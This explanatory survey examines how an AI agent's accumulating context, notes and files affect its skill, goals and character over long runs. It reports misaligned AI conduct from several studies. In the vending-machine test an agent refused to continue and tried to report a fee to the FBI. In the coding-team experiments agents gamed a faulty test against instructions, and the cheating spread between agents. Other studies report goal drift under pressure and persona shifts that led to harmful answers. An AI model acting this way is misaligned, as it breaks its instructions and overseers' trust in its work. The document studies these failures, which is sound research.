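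The researchers compared this with other methods on four tasks. One was to answer questions about large collections of code, and another was to piece together facts from 1,000 documents. The other two used lists of questions. In one, the model had to label nearly every entry and combine the results, and in the other it had to compare nearly every pair. The table gives scores out of 100 with GPT-5.

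| Method | Code, 23,000–4.2m tokens | Documents, 6–11m tokens | Labelling, 131,000 tokens | Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive language model | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The low compaction scores in the last column reflect how badly GPT-5 handles dense material in a single reading, rather than the effects of clearing. Texts of 32,000 and 131,000 tokens both fit easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000, so there was little or nothing to compact.

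The code and document tasks test clearing better, but there the compaction agent was handicapped because the researchers, to save money, had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, write the summaries. They mention no such substitution for the open model Qwen3-Coder, and with that model the recursive method beat compaction by 6 points on code (56.0 to 50.0) and about 7 on documents (44.7 to 38.0). Those leads are worthwhile but much smaller than the 21-point lead on documents with GPT-5.

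An ordinary coding agent with the text in a file also scored slightly higher than the recursive method on both of the longer tasks. Most of the benefit on those tasks seems to come from keeping the text outside the context and searching it with code. The recursive calls matter more when the answer depends on nearly every line. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the text external but drops the requirement for recursive calls, and focuses on choosing among several candidate programs for searching the text.

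Recursion can also become expensive. Zhang and colleagues found that the median run cost less than giving GPT-5 the text directly, but a few runs in which the model struggled raised the average above that cost. Letting calls make their own calls raised GPT-5's score on pairs from 58 to 76, but Qwen3-Coder often did worse because its coding errors spread to lower-level calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and runaway token use.

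More conventional agents also benefit from keeping material out of the context so that it never needs clearing. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter tool results before they entered the context, the model's score on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

In all four tasks in the recursive-model comparison, the researchers supply a fixed text before the work begins, whereas an agent's records grow as it works and contain its own mistakes. A search through the shop's notes will find the old delivery price as easily as the new one. Martin describes an agent playing Pokémon that saved a wrong note about its location. It fell through the same trapdoor in all five runs with the uncorrected notes, and avoided it once a background process had fixed the note. Martin presents this as an anecdote, but it shows that keeping everything still requires upkeep, because something has to mark which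 records are no longer true.

### Ending agents early

The developer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, describes a very simple way to stop an agent from accumulating anything. A one-line script gives a coding agent a prompt, waits for the agent to finish, and then gives the same prompt to a new one, over and over. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates Huntley's post to July 2025.

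Each agent starts with an empty context. It reads the project's specifications and a to-do list, chooses the most important item, does it, runs the relevant tests, updates the list and saves the code. Huntley insists on one item per loop because results get worse as the context fills. He admits that rereading the specifications every time is wasteful, but it means each agent works from the original instructions. Osmani warns that a goal can become less accurate as one summary replaces another.

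Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language and admits that the repository was "full of garbage, temporary files, and binaries". Agents sometimes searched for existing code, missed it and wrote it again. Some mornings the program wouldn't compile, and at one point the list of errors was long enough to fill the context window. Huntley took a month to notice that the specification, which every new agent had been reading, defined one keyword in two conflicting ways.

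Huntley responds that better prompts and more loops can solve any problem AI creates. But many of those loops are upkeep. Huntley watches the to-do list closely, often throws it out, and runs a separate planning loop in which agents compare the code with the specifications and write a new list. Sometimes it is better to discard the agents' changes and go back to an earlier version. Each agent's context stays clean because the agent is short-lived, but the files still need maintenance, and in this case a person decides when to do it.

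Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a more orderly version. The engineers found that Opus 4.5, running in a loop with compaction, could not build a good copy of the claude.ai website from a short request. It often attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened, because the summary didn't always make this clear. Later in a project, it might see plenty of finished work and declare the whole job done.

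In the new design, the first agent only prepares the project. It writes a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, along with a start-up script and a progress log. In every later session, an agent reads the log, checks that the application still runs, and picks one failing feature. After building the feature and testing it in a browser, the agent saves the code, marks the feature as passing and stops. The engineers stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because they found that the models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a plain document.

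The agents must also leave the project in what Anthropic calls a "clean state", tidy and documented well enough that a developer can start the next feature without first cleaning up an unrelated mess. So a method designed around short-lived agents makes tidying part of every agent's job.

Prabaker and Wilson explain that the Ralph Wiggum plugin for Anthropic's Claude Code keeps a single session going, compacts it when necessary and sends the agent back to work if it tries to stop early. The plugin doesn't start each loop with a fresh context, so you can't tell from a report that someone "ran Ralph overnight" whether the context was ever empty.

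The investor Tomasz Tunguz applies the idea to personal assistants. If you tell an assistant in March that you have a cold and want your morning meetings cancelled, it may still be keeping your mornings free in November. Tunguz would end the assistant's session every midnight and hand individual jobs to helpers that last about thirty seconds. Before the session ends, a summariser would save lasting preferences to a file and discard the rest of the day's material. So although Tunguz argues against long-lived agents, he still recommends nightly consolidation.

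### Is a handoff file upkeep under another name?

Writing a handoff and dropping everything else is a kind of upkeep, but it can be very hard to distinguish from compaction. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work with compaction, asks the model to write "a handoff summary for another agent". The harness then keeps only the original task, that summary and the agent's last step. The agent that continues is in almost the same position as a new one with a handoff file. That makes the finding about Sonnet 4.5 a little puzzling, since Anthropic doesn't explain what in a compacted session kept the anxiety going.

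The timing usually differs, though. Compaction tends to start when the context reaches a set size, which may be in the middle of a repair. A one-feature session ends when the feature passes its tests, when there is much less to explain. Handoff files are also easier to check, because the next agent can compare a progress log with the code and a person can correct it. Prabaker and Wilson recommend a dated log of what the agent tried, which bugs turned up and whether each fix worked, along with an up-to-date description of the project. The log spares the next session from repeating failed approaches.

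Ending agents early demands less of the model than asking it to edit its own context, because the agent never has to decide, in the middle of other work, which parts of its history to drop. But the next agent has almost nothing to go on except the files, so a false log entry or a feature wrongly marked as passing can do more damage than it would to an agent that still had the work in its context.

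### Where the disagreement lies

Almost everyone in this debate thinks accumulation can do harm, but they disagree about which part of it is harmful. Huntley and Tunguz blame the growing context and accept files that outlive each agent. The designers of Managed Agents also want to limit what the model reads at any moment, but see no harm in storing the rest. If they are right, an agent needs to select material well but seldom has to delete any. Martin's trapdoor is a problem for this position because the harm came from a stored note that the agent kept reading. Others expect better models to solve the problem by reducing the harm from the context, and perhaps from the notes as well, since newer models are also better at choosing what to write down.

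Whether clearing helps seems to depend on the model, so testing only one model can suggest the wrong general rule. *CompactionRL* reports results from turning on compaction for two models that had gone through reinforcement learning without it. One model's scores on two benchmarks fell from 52.5 to 48.2 and from 16.9 to 12.4, while the other's scores on the same benchmarks rose from 58.3 to 62.5 and from 20.2 to 23.6.

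The strongest argument for keeping the original record is what clearing it loses. *CompAct-Bench* starts with long runs in which an agent succeeded, compacts the context at an early, middle or late stage, and has an agent finish the task from there. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. Agents are inconsistent, so some of the failed attempts would probably have failed even with the full history. But if compaction caused many of the failures, even a very capable model can't yet be trusted to delete the only copy of the record.

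## Whether a growing context makes agents worse at their tasks

Much of the case for clearing an agent's context depends on "context rot", the claim that models use text less reliably as it gets longer. But as an agent works, its context also fills with material irrelevant to the current step and with the agent's own mistakes, and it may contain a task that the user explained bit by bit. These problems call for different remedies. If length itself causes the decline, almost any cut should help, but if old mistakes cause it, the harness has to remove those specifically.

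In 2025, four groups of researchers each tested one of these causes. The models they used are now old, so their experiments are better evidence of how the harm arises than of how severe it is in current agents.

### Length alone

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the information and the question in short problems. One task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. The others were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. The longer versions required no extra reasoning because the problem stayed the same.

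The researchers also asked the models to recite the information word for word to check that they could still find it. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

To test whether the essays were distracting the model, Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama's score on the sums still fell by 48 points. They then masked the filler so that the model could not read it. The only remaining difference from the short version was a gap in the words' position numbers, yet the score fell from 97% to 47%. They link this drop to training, which leaves models with a bias about where in a text things appear.

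Blank spaces hurt larger commercial models much less. At the longest setting, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every sum right. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths, and Gemini gained 6. However, one Claude model's multiple-choice score fell from 82% to about 15%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so something other than weaker reasoning was probably involved, such as answers in the wrong format.

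Du and colleagues also tried a remedy in which a model first recited the relevant information, then solved the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recitation. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, another small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. This is close to a direct test of clearing, but it is an easy case because the model already knew the question when it chose what to keep, unlike an agent partway through a long task.

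### Distracting material

An agent's context is full of near-duplicates, such as three versions of a file or five runs of the same test. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how similar material affects 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked the models about it. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The researchers then added sentences that nearly answered the question, such as advice from a college professor, or advice from the classmate that the narrator had since stopped believing.

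One such sentence lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. The advice the narrator no longer believed in is much like an outdated entry in an agent's notes.

In another test, the models answered questions about a user's past conversations, using either a history averaging 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer when they were unsure. Declining may be safer for an agent than giving a confident wrong answer.

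The models also didn't have to search the short version for the relevant parts, because the researchers had already selected them. The gap therefore measures the benefit of perfect selection, which is more than any real clearing method can be relied on to provide. Chroma makes retrieval software and benefits if people believe that models need help finding things, though it published its code.

In Chroma's tests, models found the hidden sentence more easily when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Clutter alone doesn't easily explain this. Chroma suggests that one might have expected a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay, and has no firm explanation for the opposite result.

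### The agent's own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history to vary the share of earlier answers that were wrong, while keeping its length the same. When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

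Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Larger models handled length better, but they were no better at handling their own errors.

Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or the models may have benefited because the software deleted their earlier reasoning after each turn. If the deletion helped, clearing old reasoning accounts for some of the models' resistance to earlier mistakes.

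Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, at least for Gemma 3 12B. But this task suits that method unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from the history. Asking models to check their previous answers worked less well. The checks filled the context sooner, and some models made new errors while checking.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in failed runs from three agent tests. They estimate that it appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These figures are much weaker evidence than the sums, because the researchers were looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and an agent may do that because it doesn't know a better approach.

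### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. For example, a maths problem about making snowballs became separate messages about the goal, how many a boy could make in an hour and how quickly they melted. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once.

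Most of this decline came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too early and then stick to it. In a smaller test, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause problems.

The researchers also tried repeating the user's messages, with these results on four of their six tasks:

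| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then the full list at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Adding the full list at the end made the context longer, yet it raised scores by 16 to 18 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempt, but length is unlikely to explain the original loss. GPT-4o still scored about 14 points lower with the list at the end than with the same list and no previous conversation. The earlier exchange, with its premature answers, seems to have continued to lower performance. This supports resetting the context and starting again with a complete instruction, if someone can write one.

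An agent given the full specification at the start avoids much of this problem, which matters more when the user adds requirements during the work.

### Acting on an outdated fact

Suppose a shop's owner tells an agent on Monday that delivery to Ireland costs €6, and on Thursday that it now costs €8. On Friday the agent quotes €6, even though both messages are in its context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases like this, where a fact, constraint or dependency is present in the context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. The term doesn't refer to changes in the agent's goals or manner.

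To measure state drift, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about past conversations, with every necessary fact in the prompt. The model got 36 wrong. Other language models judged these failures, and counted one as state drift only after ruling out other explanations, such as a reasoning error or a badly formatted answer. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of the 36 failures (44%) were state drift. It was the largest category of failure, but occurred on only about 5% of all the questions.

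On MemoryArena, a set of agent tasks, state drift accounted for 63.5% of failures in shopping, 38.5% in search and 19.0% in travel planning, where misunderstanding the request was much more common.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On the conversation questions, two passes of judging reached a kappa of 0.67, but agreement with a judge from a different model family was only 0.37. Human reviewers found less state drift than the models did, so Fan and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits. Kappa was close to zero when the judges tried to explain why the wrong value was used.

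The researchers built a test in which they knew the cause of each trap. In some conversations a value changes, and in others a figure calculated from that value must be updated too. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer only 14.9% of the time, although the conversations were just 3,000 to 15,000 tokens long. A memory system that recorded which facts had replaced others, and which figures depended on them, raised this to 36.3%.

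The researchers filled the test with traps and turned off the models' reasoning, so the models should do much better on ordinary work. But the texts are so short that cutting the context would not address the main difficulty. When the researchers added a record of current facts to six existing memory and retrieval systems, accuracy rose by 32 to 67 points. They compared this with adding extra text of the same length and cost, and attributed 15 to 32 of those points to how the record organised the facts. For this kind of failure, correcting the working state looks more useful than shortening it.

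### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the best-known test of agents over long runs, appears to be evidence against context rot. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. A typical run used about 25 million tokens, but the model saw only the latest 30,000 at any moment and had tools for keeping notes.

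Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run sold nothing, and every model had runs in which its performance collapsed.

The trouble usually began with a small misunderstanding. An email gave an order's arrival date, and the agent tried to restock that morning, before the goods came. The agent could have fixed this by waiting until later in the day. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed, tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime and refused to continue.

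Backlund and Petersson tested whether these breakdowns were linked to the context filling up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the context reached its limit. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They concluded that a growing context alone could not explain the failures.

The published figures do give a correlation of 0.167 between when models stopped selling and when their contexts filled, but this result depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days on average and took 111 days to fill its context. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That doesn't prove that full contexts caused the breakdowns, because a model that does more each simulated day would tend to fill its context and stop selling sooner. Nine averages are too few to settle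 the question either way.

The limit on the context is better evidence. Sonnet's context stopped growing after about 51 days, but its sales continued for another 51 on average, so growth in length can't explain a breakdown that came so much later. Losing old messages might explain it, because by then the harness was dropping the oldest text to make room. So the paper's summary goes too far in suggesting that the breakdowns don't stem from memory limits.

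The researchers also gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. That fits context rot, but they ran each setting only five times, and results varied greatly between runs.

### What current models score

The successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year and ranks models by final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, while Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which finished with less than the older Opus 5.

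These agents make a good profit over a year, whereas the 2025 models all stopped selling within about 100 days on average. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best average.

But a low balance doesn't mean that an agent got worse during the year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the test and suspected that suppliers and customers were part of a trap. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. An agent could behave like that all year without getting worse.

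The same caution applies to *AutoVend* (2026), in which one agent manages 20 machines that share a warehouse. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple program with fixed restocking rules, but that may reflect poor planning from the outset rather than a growing context.

Other recent results show that long tasks remain difficult. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a 40% pass rate on 30 programming tasks, averaging more than two hours per task, according to Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

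### Which causes have shrunk

Those scores combine all the causes, so the best clues to what has improved come from comparing models within the controlled experiments.

Length alone already affected the large models of 2024 and 2025 much less than the small ones. Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. If newer reasoning models behave the same way, agents built on them should be much less likely to copy their own mistakes. But sums are a very narrow test, and an agent's mistakes may also remain in the files it has changed.

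Reasoning did less for the other problems. In Chroma's test with past conversations, it raised scores on both the long and short versions, but a gap between them remained. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models when instructions came in pieces. They wrote longer replies, which left more room for wrong assumptions. When Fan and colleagues turned on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning for 50 questions, its score fell from 84% to 76%. A difference that small could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that reasoning fixes state drift.

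Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, studied a related failure in which requirements or past attempts stop influencing what an agent does, whether or not they are still in its context. A second model followed the agent's work, kept notes on requirements and failed attempts, and inserted a short reminder when one seemed useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 37.6% to 45.9%, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 2.4 points.

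The smaller gain suggests that the stronger model forgot less, but it could also be because Opus 4.6 wrote the reminders in both cases, so only Sonnet 4.5 had help from a more capable model. Either way, these agents improved because the reminders added text to their context at the right moment. Wu and colleagues also found that selective reminders worked better than constant ones.

### Why a decline doesn't show that pruning helps

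An agent can fail at most long tasks without getting any worse as it works. Sinha and colleagues set out the arithmetic. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps without an error is p^t. That chance falls to one half after

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. With p = 0.99 this is about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 about 693. Pruning would help such an agent only if it raised p.

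The Android results are consistent with this. Sonnet 5.5 passed 40% of the tasks, but its average completion rate, which measures how close each attempt came to a full solution, was 80.9%. An agent with an 81% chance of getting each separate part of a task right would finish a four-part task about 43% of the time and a five-part task about 35% of the time. So a gap like this could appear even if the agent worked as well in its last hour as in its first.

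Even when accuracy on individual steps does fall, the steps may be getting harder. An agent building a shop's website might start with a contact page and end with a checkout that has to work with everything built before it. Suppose it gets 98% of the early steps right and 90% of the later ones, and would do as well on each with an empty context. Pruning the context would not prevent that decline. Chroma raises the same problem with long-context tests. In one, the model has to trace links between points on a network, and a longer prompt means a larger network and so a harder puzzle.

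Long runs are also hard to compare with short ones because agents usually take more steps on harder tasks. Late in a project, an agent can be slowed down by an untidy workspace too, and clearing the context does not tidy it.

A fair test would stop an agent partway through a task and let it continue twice from the same files, once with its full history and once with a pruned one. The rewritten histories in the running-total experiment come fairly close to this. But the researchers knew which answers were wrong and that only the latest total mattered, whereas an agent pruning its own history has to work out both for itself.

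## Whether an agent's goals and character drift as it runs

Drift means a change in an agent's goals, rule-following or manner as it runs, whether or not its skill falls. For example, a shop's owner might tell an agent never to offer discounts. Three weeks later, the agent might still order stock on time and keep accurate accounts, but give 25% off to anyone who asks.

Since the model stores nothing between calls, drift during a run has to come from text the agent carries forward in its context, notes or files. A complete reset would therefore remove the drift, but the agent would also lose everything else it had learned during the run. It is less clear whether clearing only some of the text works, and which text causes the drift.

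As with loss of skill, only comparisons between different histories help determine whether an agent needs upkeep. Many reports of drift show only that an agent behaved differently later.

### Goals under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as making a profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, news stories and emails from investors pushed the agent towards a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions. The drift score compares each agent with one that faced no pressure. If the unpressured agent puts 80% of its money into stocks that suit its goal and the pressured agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

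When the instructions only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two most capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Adding a few sentences telling the agent to pursue only that goal greatly reduced the drift. Much of the drift therefore looks like a response to vague instructions, just as a fund manager might reasonably take notice if investors kept writing about pollution.

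In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase, but unevenly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for new investments never rose above zero in 240 runs, some with profit phases of over 90,000 tokens. However, it sometimes failed to sell stocks left over from the profit phase.

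Arike and colleagues then tested whether the detour's length caused the drift. They replaced the detour with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, and drift almost disappeared in most cases. In another test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

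### Taking over another agent's history

Newer models drift much less on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Inherited Goal Drift* with more explicit instructions, on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer models showed practically no drift over 30 steps.

The researchers then gave each model the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let the model continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before answering resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In another version, GPT-4o mini's history included a 32-step detour, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

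So the same models that kept to their goal after 30 steps of their own drifted from it after 30 steps of another agent's. That is good evidence that the transcript's content matters, but clearing the transcript may not be enough, because the score depends on which stocks the fund holds, and the new agent inherits those too. After the detour, many models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they already had. An agent with an empty context would still have to notice and sell those stocks, much as a coding agent has to find and remove bad files.

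A model's own history can also outweigh a new instruction. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned first. The researchers did not test a reset, which seems an obvious remedy.

The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over a run that had already drifted. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Drift is not always bad, since many people would prefer an agent that abandoned the goal of putting insured patients first.

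### One cheat is enough

The best evidence on how much history it takes comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent could also cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer, which the instructions forbade.

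When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a further experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
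| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example caused most of the harm. The 44% in the first row is probably due largely to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. In a separate test, 30 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it. So a single line in the instructions can have a large effect before any history builds up.

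Most of these experiments are on teams, but their results also apply to an agent working alone. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

Vaid also came close to testing upkeep. Agents solved one problem while shown either an accepted cheat or an empty record, then moved to a new problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated again, against 32% of the others. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. The figures were then 39% and 32%, a gap small enough to be chance with 168 agents in each group.

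But the reset worked in a clean workspace. If the accepted cheat had still been in the shared file, the fresh agent could have read and copied it. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not make it safe to leave there either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. These experiments did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, but Vaid suggests doing so.

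Adding text also helped. In one test without acceptance labels, a teammate's warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents where no submission was labelled as accepted, cheating spread on the first problem but did not carry over to the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

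### Opinions after talking and reading

An agent may also pick up opinions from its work. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models questions with an empty context, had them complete a task, and asked the same questions again with the task still in the context. They also gave the models tools and checked whether their choice of action implied a different opinion.

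GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%, after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. The other model was trying to change their minds, and the percentages do not distinguish giving way to pressure from being persuaded by a good argument.

The reading and research tasks are more like an agent's ordinary work, because nobody was trying to persuade the model. The researchers gave models long political texts or had them research political topics, then repeated 51 survey questions:

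| Model | Stated opinion, after reading | Stated opinion, after research | Action, after reading | Action, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |

Agents' stated opinions changed much less after research than after reading. Geng and colleagues think this is partly because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. But the agents' actions changed about as often after research as after reading, so summarising doesn't necessarily protect an agent from what it reads. Checking only an agent's stated opinions could miss changes in its actions.

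Models' opinions generally shifted more as they read more of two conservative texts, up to 80,000 tokens, but with two progressive texts a shift tended to appear early or not at all. During persuasion, models' stated opinions changed within the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation continued.

Removing the relevant passages did not reliably help. Using a smaller set of texts and ten questions, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each question. Grok 4 changed 86.7% of its answers after reading conservative texts with ten sentences missing, and 90% with 200 missing. The researchers suggest that the overall framing matters more than particular facts. If so, an agent that prunes its context sentence by sentence may struggle to find what is influencing it. The researchers asked the questions straight after each task, so the results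 do not show how long the changes last.

Some other studies find little drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, a 2026 study of simulated conversations, had models play invented people and compared each person's values in the first two conversations with those in the full history. By the stricter of two measures, values drifted in 1.9% of the people played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. This fits Dongre and colleagues' finding that drift levelled off in short conversations.

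### The usual assistant and other characters

Developers train models to behave like a helpful assistant, but a model can play many other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked inside three open models for what distinguishes the assistant from other characters. They recorded each model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it writes, while it answered questions normally and while it played up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for normal answers. The result is a direction in the model's activations called the assistant axis. A model's position along this axis tracks how close it is to its usual character.

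The team then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual character during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

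The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. That suggests an agent might move back towards its usual character as soon as someone gives it a practical task. However, the latest message usually depends on what came before it. Lu and colleagues did not compare full conversations with shortened ones in this analysis, so the result is evidence that a model's position changes, but it does not show what effect clearing earlier messages would have.

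Their own remedy leaves the history alone. It sets a minimum position τ on the axis v and adjusts the activations h whenever they fall below it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough to bring it back to τ; otherwise the last term is zero and nothing changes. On prompts that used role-play to get harmful answers, this correction cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

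Fifteen turns is very short for an agent. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex, the longest with thousands of agent steps. They copied a session at several points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, and then discarded the copies so the questions could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

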